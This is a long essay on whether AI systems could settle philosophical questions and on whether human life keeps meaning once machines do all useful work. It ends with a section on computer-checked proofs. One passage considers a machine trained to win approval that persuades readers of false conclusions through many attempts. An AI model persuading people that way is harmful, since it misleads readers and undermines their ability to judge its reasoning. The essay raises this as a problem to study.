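People can enjoy a machine's mazurka without agreeing on whether it is better than Chopin's, but someone who asks whether we have free will usually wants the answer. Philosophers have argued about that question for more than two thousand years without agreeing. Bostrom's suggestion that we are not smart enough to answer it would explain why. In *Transhumanist Values*, he compared us to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall. Our theories may be shadows too, simplified to fit inside a human brain. He offered this only as a possibility, supported mainly by the comparison with chimpanzees.

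### Bostrom's advice to wait

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom drew a practical conclusion. He began with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, quotes the passage at length. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

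1. A discovery makes information available earlier, so its value is the value of having the information sooner, not the value of the information itself.
2. For many questions in philosophy and pure mathematics, having the answer a little sooner makes little difference.
3. Superintelligent machines, or even moderately enhanced humans, would answer these questions better than we can.
4. Whether we will have such successors, and whether they will be competent, depends on work that cannot wait.
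5. So some of the best minds should put off the eternal questions and do that work first.

Bostrom exempted philosophical problems that bear on human survival. He added in a footnote that it is probably very good that some people follow their curiosity wherever it leads.

The argument leaves out the people who will die before the answer comes. A philosopher of seventy who leaves free will to the machines of 2060 will almost certainly never learn what they conclude, which is a real loss to her, though a small one beside the extinction of humanity. Bostrom's exemption may also cover more philosophy than it seems to. In *Superintelligence 29*, an online discussion of the chapter, one reader objected that the hardest problems in the book are philosophical, above all the problem of what we mean by "value". People who build a machine to act on their behalf may need to know which beings can suffer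 and whether a copied mind is the same person as the original, in which case much of ethics and the philosophy of mind would be urgent.

Haggstrom thought the advice to wait was wise but noticed an odd consequence of valuing discoveries by time saved. Two teams announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, a problem in probability, on the same day. Suppose that without the two teams the proof would have taken another ten years. By this measure, each team's work was worthless because the other team already had a proof, yet together they saved ten years. A philosopher who values her research this way cannot work out what it is worth without knowing what everyone else is about to discover, though this does not refute the advice.

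### Whether a more intelligent machine would be a better philosopher

Bostrom assumed that superintelligent machines would be good at philosophy. Chalmers examined that assumption in his 2010 paper on the singularity. An intelligence explosion would improve philosophy only if skill at philosophy tends to rise with skill at building machines, and Chalmers did not assume that it does. He thought intelligence might be more closely connected with the capacity to calculate than with wisdom.

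He also described an indirect route, in which a machine that need not be wise itself designs wise machines. But the designing machine would still need some way to recognise wisdom in what it had built.

Anyone who wants to hand ethics over to machines must also take a side in a long-standing dispute about whether rationality makes a being moral. David Hume held that a fully rational being could have any values, while Immanuel Kant held that it would be moral. If Kant was right, and intelligence brings rationality with it, then an intelligence explosion would also be what Chalmers called a "morality explosion", and we would have good reason to trust a superintelligence's moral views. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could reason flawlessly and still have cruel values. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but was not certain.

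### Why philosophers do not converge

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argued that philosophers have converged on the truth about the big questions far less than scientists have. He cited his 2009 survey with David Bourget, in which about 47 per cent of some 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments answered thirty questions. The only view that had more than 80 per cent support was that the external world exists and we can know about it. Fifty-nine per cent thought free will was compatible with earlier events determining everything we do. The three main theories of right action received 26, 24 and 18 per cent.

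He also compared the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Mathematicians have clearly solved around ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved another seven, while philosophers have reached consensus on none of Russell's. The comparison is suggestive, but Hilbert chose problems he hoped mathematicians could solve. Maslen's *Does Philosophy Make Less Progress than Other Academic Fields?* (2024) argues that we cannot yet say whether it does.

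Chalmers traced the disagreement to premises that opponents can reject without giving up much. Suppose someone argues that nobody acts freely, because the laws of nature fix what our brains do and nobody can change those laws. An opponent can accept all the physics and deny that freedom requires the power to change the laws. She can keep her view, and she now knows more about what it commits her to. According to Chalmers, philosophical arguments typically lead to this kind of "sophisticated disagreement".

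Colin McGinn and the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen blame the limits of human intelligence for the fact that philosophers have so few premises that nobody can reject. Van Inwagen argued that our record makes it implausible that we are far above the level of ability needed to answer the big questions. Since it would be a coincidence if we were only just at that level, he concluded that we are probably below it. Chalmers replied that we already seem to be only just clever enough for a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions, so it would not be so surprising if the same were true of philosophy.

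He also observed that the ablest philosophers disagree about as much as the rest. This suggests that a little more intelligence would not settle philosophical questions. But the questions may simply be too hard for any human, in which case a great deal more intelligence might still settle them.

The rival explanations imply different futures for machine philosophy:

- We may lack evidence. A machine would then have to run experiments, or wait for someone else to, and brilliance alone would not be enough. Chalmers doubted that this goes deep, since mathematicians also work a long way from observation and still agree.
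- Our intuitions may clash. One person finds it obvious that a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five, and another finds it obvious that five deaths are worse than one. A machine could make both positions more consistent without bringing them any closer together.
- Some questions may be badly formed. Chalmers thought that many disputes about free will are partly about what the words mean. A machine might be very good at exposing this, and people might then lose interest in the question instead of getting an answer. He did not think that the problem of how mind and body are related would disappear in this way.

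When people agree on what would count as an answer to a question but cannot find one, the best explanation is that they lack the intelligence. Such agreement is usual in mathematics but rare in philosophy, so Bostrom's conjecture is probably true of fewer philosophical questions than he hoped. Chalmers thought we have no strong reason to believe or deny that humans can solve the big questions, and he recommended carrying on as if we can.

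### Telling a better philosopher from a more persuasive one

Suppose a machine claims to have solved the problem of free will, and its argument convinces nearly everyone who reads it. The machine may have found the truth or just learned what convinces people. Checking the logic would not settle which, because the premises could still be false.

A reader who spots four out of five bad arguments can still be misled by a machine that produces enough of them. If it makes ten separate attempts to persuade her of the same false conclusion, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of success, at least one will succeed about 89 per cent of the time. A machine trained to win readers' approval has in effect made many more attempts than that. Human philosophers also learn what persuades their colleagues, but they are only about as clever as those colleagues.

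The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, contrasts ethics with forecasting. We can't yet check a forecast about 2040, but we can check the same forecaster's predictions for 2025. In ethics we never get that kind of feedback. We can find out whether philosophers came to agree about slavery, but whether they were right to agree is itself a moral question.

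### What the experiments tested

In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser published the best-known test of whether readers can tell a philosopher from a machine. They trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, and put ten philosophical questions to both. For each question, readers saw Dennett's answer and four by the machine and tried to pick out his, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51 per cent of the time; the researchers had expected at least 80. Readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well as the experts, and ordinary participants barely beat chance.

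The experiment tested only whether the machine could sound like Dennett. An answer could fool the experts and still be poor philosophy, and Dennett's own answers might be wrong.

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues tested quality more directly by comparing advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with the advice that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives in "The Ethicist", a column in *The New York Times*. Americans who read both rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But readers who rate advice as correct are reporting that it convinced them, and a more agreeable adviser could have earned the same scores with worse advice.

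Researchers can avoid this difficulty by testing for consistency, which they can do without knowing the right answer. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder put moral dilemmas to people and to several language models. Most of the models tended to answer "no" whether they were asked about doing something or about not doing it, so their verdict changed when only the wording did. People showed no such tendency. A good philosopher would not make this mistake, but a machine that stopped making it could still hold dreadful views.

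Also in 2025, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 criteria for grading how a model reasons about them. They found that models' scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict their scores on MoReBench. This is some evidence for Chalmers's warning that abilities may not improve together, though the grading depends on experts' opinions of what good moral reasoning includes.

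These models are now old. *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, an essay for AI Impacts, doubted that language models could produce novel philosophy, since they seemed largely to reproduce and adapt existing text. AI systems have since found new proofs in mathematics, so a general doubt that they can produce anything new no longer holds. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives his impression that current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates and worse than doctoral students, though another philosopher might rank them differently.

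### Plans for automating philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, thinks people should study metaphilosophy, which asks what philosophy is and how it makes progress. *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?* describes two kinds of machine he has considered. If people understood philosophical progress well enough to write down a method for it, they could program a "white-box" machine to follow that method. Otherwise, they could train a "black-box" machine on examples of human philosophy without understanding how it worked.

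Dai has doubts about both. Nobody has such a method, and it would be hard to ensure that a powerful black-box machine was safe. He is not hopeful that people will solve the problems themselves either, given their record. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems is bound to lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. Philosophers also disagree about metaphilosophy, which is a difficulty for his white-box machine. In Chalmers's survey, 50 per cent favoured naturalism, roughly the view that philosophy is continuous with science, and 26 per cent rejected it.

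Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, sets a more modest goal. He points out that philosophers often extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that machines will have to do the same. Most people can recognize crude manipulation, but a superintelligence could predict how a person would respond to every possible way of putting a question, and it would have to judge which of those ways were manipulative. It could not settle this by asking the person, because the answer might depend on how it asked.

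He suspects that such questions may have no objectively right answer, and that people still care how machines settle them. He therefore wants machines to do "human-like philosophy", the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He expects sufficiently advanced machines to be capable of it, but thinks it will be harder to make them disposed to do it, because a machine could predict exactly how people would extend the idea of manipulation without acting on it. His suggestions include training on the best human examples and using people's ability to judge philosophy they could not have written.

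Carlsmith admits that this may be harder than other kinds of training, because there is little feedback in ethics and different people might endorse different conclusions even after long reflection. But he doesn't think everything has to be right the first time, since people constantly make philosophical mistakes and usually have a chance to correct them.

Carlsmith's proposal fits ethics better than metaphysics. If Bostrom is right that human philosophers see only shadows, a machine that reasoned as they do might have the same limits. Carlsmith could reply that people would endorse better methods if they understood them, but they would still have to recognise a better method when a machine showed them one.

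Bentham's Bulldog is more ambitious. He puts the chance that people could in principle build machines that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 per cent. In one of his plans, human philosophers grade machines on skill, not agreement, until the machines are somewhat better than their graders. Those machines then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. He concedes that the best possible Kantian may be no more or less skilled than the best possible utilitarian, in which case the plan would produce excellent machines that still disagreed.

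He prefers a plan he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. Engineers would build several superintelligences that reason differently, some giving more weight to simplicity and others to intuitions about particular cases. The engineers would test them on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask the best performers philosophical questions. This would at least screen out bad reasoners. But a strong preference for simple theories might help a machine in physics and mislead it in ethics, where "maximise pleasure" is a very simple theory that many people think is false.

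### Taking a machine's word for it

Even a perfectly reliable machine might not be able to do our philosophy for us. In a 2009 paper on moral testimony, the British philosopher Alison Hills described a woman, Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but begins to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but she can't explain why, and she would have to ask again about leather shoes. Hills argued that we should aim at moral understanding, partly because a good person acts for the reasons that make an action right.

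The objection is strong when someone wants to work out how to live, but weaker when they have to act. A doctor who must decide tonight which of two patients gets the only ventilator would not be missing the point by relying on a wiser colleague. People already defer to experts, including priests and ethics committees, when they don't trust their own judgment. But they usually choose advisers whose values they share, and they may not know a machine's values.

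*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that professional philosophers have long been sceptical about settling philosophical questions by expert testimony, yet divide their work into small technical problems, as if they relied on one another's findings. It is hard to see why they divide the work if they don't rely on those findings, but if they do, they need some other reason to refuse to rely on a more reliable machine.

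They also can't easily say that the answers never mattered. Chalmers agrees that understanding and clarity are worth having, but he suspects that most philosophers mainly want to find the truth, and he thinks settling for less means aiming lower. Haggstrom considered the idea that the process of discovery matters more than the result, and that an ordinary human has to carry it out. He found this arbitrary for mathematics, because so few people can enjoy the proofs. The idea is more plausible for philosophy, because almost everyone has wondered about free will, and many people would like to think it through even if the answer already existed.

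A machine could also give its reasons. Students of Kant's ethics usually follow his arguments, dispute them and keep the ones that hold up, rather than taking his word for it. They could study a machine's arguments in the same way, as the scholars in Lem's *Golem XIV* did while Golem was still lecturing. Someone who saw for herself why the machine was right would have the understanding that Eleanor lacks.

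But she could also reject its premises, as philosophers reject one another's. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog predicted that a superintelligence will tell us there are no objective moral truths, and that philosophers like him will refuse to accept it. They might refuse out of stubbornness or because they had noticed a bad premise, and anyone who wanted to know which would have to go through the argument herself.

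## 1978 to 2025: Whether life has meaning when no human work is needed

Someone who checks a machine's argument about free will for herself may be doing something nobody needs her to do. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that every worthwhile activity in a perfect world would be like this. In his comic dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978), the insect from Aesop's fable has played all summer while the ants stored food. With winter coming, he would rather starve than work, and he spends his last days explaining to his disciples why games are worth dying for.

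### Games in a world without need

The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) presents the Grasshopper's argument against the ants. Prudent people give up something good, such as leisure, only when they must to get something better, such as survival. They also try to make these sacrifices as rare as possible, and ideally to end them. If they ever succeeded completely, nobody would need prudence, and people would have to decide what all the work had been for.

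Suits's answer was games. Ludwig Wittgenstein had used games as his main example of something that nobody can define, but Suits defined playing one as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition has three parts:

- The player has a goal that makes sense outside the game, such as getting a ball into a hole.
- The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there by hand.
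- The player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

Hurka and Tasioulas point out in *Games and the Good* (2006) that a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game. He would be playing one if he owned the machine but left it in the barn for the challenge.

Suits then imagined a Utopia in which people can have anything they want at once. According to Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, this includes complete scientific understanding of the universe, which they get by snapping their fingers. After a while, some of them go back to building houses with wood and bricks because it takes skill. The argument runs roughly as follows:

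1. In Utopia, people can have any result without working for it.
2. So anyone who works towards a result there is choosing a needlessly difficult way to get it.
3. People who do this willingly, for the sake of the activity, are playing a game.
4. What people would do when they need nothing is what is worth doing for its own sake.
5. So a life of games is, in Suits's phrase, the "ideal of existence".

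The second step leaves out activities that don't aim at a result, such as talking to a friend or listening to a song. Suits argued that art, love and friendship would also disappear from Utopia, because they depend on people lacking something. This is hard to believe of friendship, since two people who need nothing from each other can still enjoy a walk together. The fourth step is also doubtful, because doing an activity after one's needs are met doesn't show that it is better than the activities that met them.

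Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, argue that by Suits's own definition nobody in Utopia can play a game. Suits held that a game's rules make players use inefficient methods, and he defined efficiency as using as little as possible of a *limited* resource. Nothing is limited in Utopia, so no method there is inefficient. In a sequel, Suits wrote that games create their own scarcity, as poker does by allowing only 52 cards. Erspamer and Ridge reply that poker's rules cannot rule out an easier way to win, because following them is the only way to win. They suggest defining games by difficulty instead, as Hurka does, since a hole-in-one is hard however many golf balls the golfer has.

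That repair preserves the games, but Suits himself doubted that games alone could satisfy people. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper foresees Utopians deciding that a life of only games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than computer-built ones and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again, and they finally ban the computers. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, describes an unpublished myth in which Suits took the idea further. People bored by paradise invent rules to make life harder. Their descendants forget that the rules were optional and work to abolish hardship, and when they succeed, they are bored again.

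### What difficulty is worth

The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka explained why games might be worth playing even though their goals are trivial. He thinks achievement is good in itself, and greater when a person has to reach many other goals on the way. To illustrate this, he gave each goal one unit of value, plus one for every other goal that served as a means to it.

Suppose a climber reaches a summit by way of two camps and must fix two ropes to reach each camp. The four ropes are worth 1 unit each, the camps 3 each and the summit 7, for a total of 17. These values don't depend on whether the summit is a good place to be. Seven unconnected successes would be worth 7, and a helicopter ride to the summit would be worth 1. If a storm turns the climber back just below the top, her total is 10.

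The numbers are only illustrative, and a climber could raise her score by fixing ropes she didn't need. Hurka partly prevents this by giving little value to repeating the same task. John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of *Games and the Good*, disagreed with Hurka and thought the main good in games is play, not achievement. This matters for people who are bad at games, since a bad tennis player may achieve very little and still enjoy the afternoon.

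Hurka also admitted that games lack something found in work like a doctor's. That work is difficult, and it cures people who would otherwise have stayed ill. He thought this gives the work itself extra value, beyond the value of the cure. In Utopia someone could carry out the same procedures, but pushing a button could have cured her patients. Hurka concluded that a perfect world cannot contain the good of producing valuable things that would not otherwise exist. It might still be the better world overall. Compassion for real pain is also good, but nobody would keep pain going to preserve it.

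### Danaher on work and achievement

John Danaher, an Irish philosopher and legal scholar, treated Suits's fable as a possible plan. In a 2016 essay for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, he argued that people could flourish in a life of games after work ended. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), he described Suits's world as one in which mind-reading machines build a house as soon as someone thinks of it.

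John Danaher opened his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019) by claiming that work is bad for most people and that we should hasten its end. But he also thought that machines would threaten people's sense of agency outside work. He considered two responses. People could merge with machines to stay useful, as Kurzweil had proposed, or they could stop competing to produce useful results and spend their time on games, crafts and other low-stakes pursuits. He preferred the second, which he called a virtual utopia, though it needn't involve computers and could include a chess game in the park.

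Danaher then joined the philosopher Sven Nyholm to examine more closely what people would lose at work. They argued that four things affect how great an achievement is:

- the value of the result;
- how far the person brought it about, and not luck or somebody else;
- what it cost in effort, time and commitment;
- whether the person took it on voluntarily.

Automation can reduce the first three even for people who keep their jobs. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm no longer has to plan anything, and he contributes less to the result. Working faster doesn't restore what he lost, because the extra effort goes into a less valuable contribution. People who direct machines usually fare better, but not always. AlphaGo's designers built a program that beat Lee Sedol, but they did not work out its winning moves.

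In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) distinguishes a weak version of this argument, that automation removes some opportunities for achievement, from a strong version, that it leaves fewer overall. The warehouse example supports only the weak version, because the same technology might create better jobs elsewhere. But if machines could do every useful task better than people, there would be no better jobs to move to.

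Danaher and Nyholm suggested that people might then look for achievement in hobbies, sport and family projects, which can be difficult and are usually voluntary. But a nurse who takes up chess after losing her job no longer helps patients, so she has still lost something on the first of the four counts.

### Bostrom's Deep Utopia

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asked what people would live for if superintelligence arrived safely, everyone shared in the benefits, and no problems remained. Earlier writers had mostly imagined what Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls shallow utopias, where people still have problems but handle them better.

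He distinguished two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines take over paid work, but people still have practical reasons to do things for themselves, such as exercising to stay fit or studying to learn Greek. In deep redundancy, those reasons disappear too. Tiny machines could condition a person's muscles while she slept, and a machine could edit her brain so she woke up knowing Greek. The publisher's description, which Skeptic reprints, calls this a "post-instrumental" condition, in which our efforts "are not needed for any practical purpose".

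Someone who only wants tomatoes has no reason to garden in such a world, but if she wants to have grown them herself, no machine can do that for her. People often want to be the one who does something, so deep redundancy covers less than it first seems to. The Independent mentions a child's drawing for its parents as one of Bostrom's few exceptions.

Bostrom argued that parenting might not be another, because a superintelligence could build a substitute parent who never lost patience and always knew what the child needed. He wrote that you might then be slightly harming your child "whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". If that is right, a father who insisted on reading the bedtime story himself would be putting his own wish to be needed ahead of his daughter's good.

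Bostrom later gave a reason for the father to keep reading. He told the podcaster Johnathan Bi that continuing an existing relationship has value, even if a robot could do the job better and nobody would notice the switch. A daughter who found out at twenty that a replica had read to her might well feel cheated. This reason is stronger for the father of a ten-year-old than for the father of a newborn, who has less of a relationship to continue. Parenting would also take up only part of a life, since people in this future would live for a very long time, as the writer Calum Chace notes. A woman who spent 25 years of a thousand-year life raising children would have 975 left to fill.

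Bostrom thought that much could still make such a life good. He listed five things:

- pleasure, which machines could make more intense and more reliable;
- the quality of experience, such as attending closely to something beautiful or true;
- activities that people do for their own sake;
- artificial purposes, which people adopt in order to have something to pursue;
- ties to other people and to traditions, which give people things to do that a machine can't do for them.

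A life of pleasure alone would be that of Kass's contented cow, so the other items on the list have to answer the worry about meaning. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* adds Bostrom's "gift of purpose", which a person receives when a friend needs her in particular to do something. The reviewer also complains that Bostrom wrote mostly about people like us, when people able to redesign their own minds would soon be very different. They could choose to remove their need for purpose along with their boredom, which raises the earlier dispute again over whether this would solve the problem or only stop them from noticing it.

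### Whether a made-up purpose is enough

A marathon runner knows that a bus would get her to the finish sooner, and this doesn't spoil the race. So people can care about a goal they know they have made unnecessarily hard, without the delusions of Suits's Utopians. But the runner usually also has a job and a family who depend on her, so the popularity of marathons is weak evidence about people who would have nothing else.

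A needed purpose also gives people a reason to continue after they lose interest in it. A nurse who is tired of nursing at three in the morning still has a patient, while a man who is tired of building a cathedral from matchsticks can go to bed and may find no reason ever to finish it. People can make a made-up purpose more binding by joining a team or making a promise, since stopping would then let someone else down.

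Bostrom's gift of purpose goes further. Suppose a woman wants a scarf knitted by her brother, and no machine-made scarf will do, however fine. His knitting then produces something valuable that would not otherwise exist, which is the good Hurka thought Utopia had to exclude. But she has to want the scarf. If he knows she asked for it only to keep him busy, he is again only playing a game.

Made-up purposes can therefore supply challenge, skill, companionship and, when someone else really cares about the result, some usefulness. They can't supply the usefulness of curing a disease, because the machines have already cured it. The size of that loss depends on how central such usefulness was to a person's life. It would be small for someone who already lives for fishing and her grandchildren, and large for a surgeon who has few interests outside the hospital.

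### Lederman's twilight

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote about the loss as someone who expects to suffer it. He described having fits of dread about once a week at the prospect of everyone losing their job.

He began with discovery. As a boy he admired the polar explorers Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott. Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 and Scott a month later, "without the reward of priority". Nobody can be first to a place that someone has already reached, so worthwhile discoveries are scarce. If machines make all the remaining ones, humans will no longer be able to devote their lives to discovery.

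Lederman once found this a strong reason for dread, but he came to think that what matters about a discovery is the joy of making it, the understanding it brings and the practical problems it solves, rather than being first. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he still relieved suffering on Earth.

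The example is convincing about priority, but it gives a redundant scientist less comfort than it may seem to. The alien never told anyone on Earth about penicillin, so Fleming still made a difference. If a machine publishes its results, a scientist who later makes the same discovery is neither first nor useful. He could still have the joy and the understanding, the parts of Lederman's list that don't depend on the discovery being new to other people.

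Lederman agreed that service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs or wants, is good in itself and that its end would be a real loss. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the modern use of "robot", an engineer protests that there was "something great in humility". Lederman thought the pessimists who share this feeling overlook how bad most work is. He mentioned Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who cycled to Tibet and back, then wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" that spread among overworked young Chinese. He also thought it narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because you lose the chance to be a hero.

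That last argument is strong. A firefighter may love her work, but if she hoped for more fires, we would think something had gone wrong with her. Losing the chance to help people could never justify keeping them in need, though she might still have something to miss if the fires stopped.

Lederman agreed that she would, and called the feeling grief. He drew a comparison with Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. The local dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, chestnuts dried on a grate and porridge made from chestnut flour. Young people there no longer speak the dialects, and hardly anyone would go back to the days when families depended on chestnuts for food. He argued that people can reasonably grieve for a way of life while knowing that its end was for the best.

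He could not argue away the part of his dread that concerned belonging. He felt part of humanity's great projects, such as the growth of knowledge and the creation of art. His research was in what he called a little backwater, and he couldn't follow every detail of the best work, but he understood enough to feel that he shared in it. If superintelligent machines carried on those projects, he feared that their work would be as alien to him as human work is to a cockroach, a comparison he took from Hofstadter.

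People can belong to a project by contributing to it or by understanding it. A mason on a medieval cathedral might not have understood the geometry of the vault, but the builders needed his stones. A football supporter contributes almost nothing to a goal, but she understands the game and says "we scored". Lederman fears a future in which he could neither contribute to the work nor follow it. If the machines explained their work well enough for him to follow the main ideas, he could at least belong in the way a supporter does.

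He did not think this would make life worse on balance. People would still have love, friendship and marvellous art made by machines. They would also have Suits's games, which he preferred to call artificial projects, and could still work on becoming who they want to be. But this consoled him little, because he had trained to produce knowledge and not merely to acquire it.

Readers disagreed about whether other people would cope. One replied that most people could not find real meaning without objectives "that go beyond games", and that only academics would imagine otherwise. Lederman suspected that academics actually depend on their work more than most people do. Another reader, retired for over four years, said he watched films, played video games and was happy without looking for meaning.

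### The hunter-gatherer comparison

The heads of two leading AI companies are more confident. Lederman quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who suggests that hunter-gatherers might have imagined that life without hunting would be meaningless and that our well-fed society was "devoid of purpose". Sam Altman of OpenAI says that our jobs might look fake to subsistence farmers and that future jobs may look fake to us, but he has no doubt that those jobs will feel important to the people doing them.

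The comparison is a good reason to distrust our imagination. Nobody who hunted antelope for a living could have foreseen how much a person might care about the history of the oboe. But it leaves out how some people experienced the loss of hunting. Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people of Montana, said of the time after the buffalo disappeared that "after this nothing happened". The philosopher Jonathan Lear wrote *Radical Hope* (2006) about that remark. The Crow had also lost most of their land and been forced onto a reservation, so the end of hunting wasn't the only cause of their despair. Still, people whose whole way of life has ended may take little comfort in knowing that their descendants will adapt.

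Lederman agrees with the optimists that the next generation would probably be fine. But their comparison with the shift from hunting to farming does not address his fear about belonging, because humans ran the farms, and a hunter's granddaughter could learn to do anything that her neighbours did. No earlier society handed its largest projects to minds that its cleverest members could not follow. Altman's prediction is also about how future jobs will *feel*, and a person can feel important to a project that would go on just as well without her.

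The optimists would have a better answer if people could understand much of what the machines did. Chess players have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas. Although a chess position is much simpler than a civilisation, this suggests that people might be able to understand at least part of such a future.

### Ten years on a theorem that a machine has proved

Suppose a forty-year-old mathematician learns that a machine has proved the theorem she has always wanted to prove. The proof is public, and a computer has checked it. She decides not to read it, works on the problem for ten years, and finds a proof of her own.

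By Suits's definition, she has been playing a game. Her goal was a proof of the theorem, and she made a rule against getting one the easiest way, like someone doing a crossword without looking at the answers at the back of the newspaper. If a colleague had told her the key idea in the third year, he would have brought her closer to a proof but spoiled the game for her.

She gets full credit under Hurka's sum. If her theorem rests on two smaller results, and each of those on two more, she has the climber's 17 units, the same as if she had been first. She would have 10 if she had established everything except the final step, and 1 if she had only looked up the machine's proof. But because the machine was first, she lacks the further good of giving the world a proof it did not have, which Hurka thought considerable. Tasioulas would also ask whether she had enjoyed the ten years.

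A mathematician who proves a theorem herself instead of reading the published proof meets three of Danaher and Nyholm's four criteria for achievement. She used her own skill, the work demanded a great deal of her, and she chose it freely, but her result adds little to what was already known. Danaher and Nyholm also say that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. To someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, refusing to read the proof does exactly that. Suits holds that the refusal makes the game possible. Which of them is right about her depends on whether she wanted to know the theorem or to find it herself.

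In Bostrom's terms, she has adopted an artificial purpose. In his deep utopia, she could have had an understanding of the proof put into her brain overnight. If her old teacher had asked her to find a proof herself because he wanted to see one of his students do it, the purpose would not be wholly artificial, and her proof would give him something that the machine's could not.

Lederman would say that coming second doesn't matter, because she still has the joy and the understanding. He would also admit that in her place he would find little comfort in this. Her success wouldn't settle his fear about belonging either. She understands one theorem thoroughly, but the machines have spent those ten years working on other things, and she may be unable to follow any of that work. The optimists might answer that a student who grew up with machine proofs would find spending a decade on a theorem no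 odder than training for a marathon. But she began her career hoping to settle an open question, so she may not see it that way.

All these verdicts change if the machine's proof is so long or so strange that nobody understands it. Suppose she wanted to know *why* the theorem is true, and could not have learned this from the machine's proof. Then she wasn't playing a game, because the ten years were not a needless obstacle; she had no easier way to find out. If other people can follow her proof, she has also given them something that the machine had not. But if the machine could have explained the theorem to her in an afternoon, she was playing a game.

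## 2026: The great mathematical problems AI solved, and how much of the proofs people understood

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. Within a day, people around the world had confirmed by computer that it was correct. But it ran to 17 million lines of code, and nobody, including Alpöge, could explain all of it. Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asked whether anyone ever could.

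### Formal proof and Lean

Mathematicians usually write proofs for other experts, so they leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. Occasionally one of those steps turns out to be false. A formal proof includes every step, and each one must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules.

In Lean, a program called the kernel checks the steps of a proof. The kernel is simple enough for people to read, as Cutts explains in *AI is turning math into a science* (2026), and it works the same way whether the proof has ten lines or ten million. Anyone who trusts the kernel can skip the proof and read only the statement of the theorem.

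They do have to read the statement, though. If someone defined "prime" to mean "equal to 7", the kernel would accept a proof that there is only one prime. Lean's users reduce this risk by sharing a library, Mathlib, with standard definitions that experts have examined.

### A proof that nobody could survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. For the first time, mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a famous proof that nobody could read in full. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then spent about 1,200 hours checking that, whichever arrangement the map contained, a smaller map would also need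 five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no such map exists.

The American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, objected that this was not a proof in the traditional sense. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof, which means looking it over and checking it from beginning to end.
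2. No person can survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof.
3. We believe that part because we believe the computer worked properly, and we believe that from experience, as we trust a laboratory instrument.
4. So if we accept the theorem, we have changed what we mean by "proof" and let experimental evidence into mathematics.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof only in order to check it, so finding another way to check doesn't change the meaning of "proof". Mathematicians also rely on experience when they trust their memory of page 1 while reading page 90. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a system similar to Lean. This made the third step less worrying, because people now had to trust a small kernel instead of a large special-purpose program, but the proof was no easier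 to survey.

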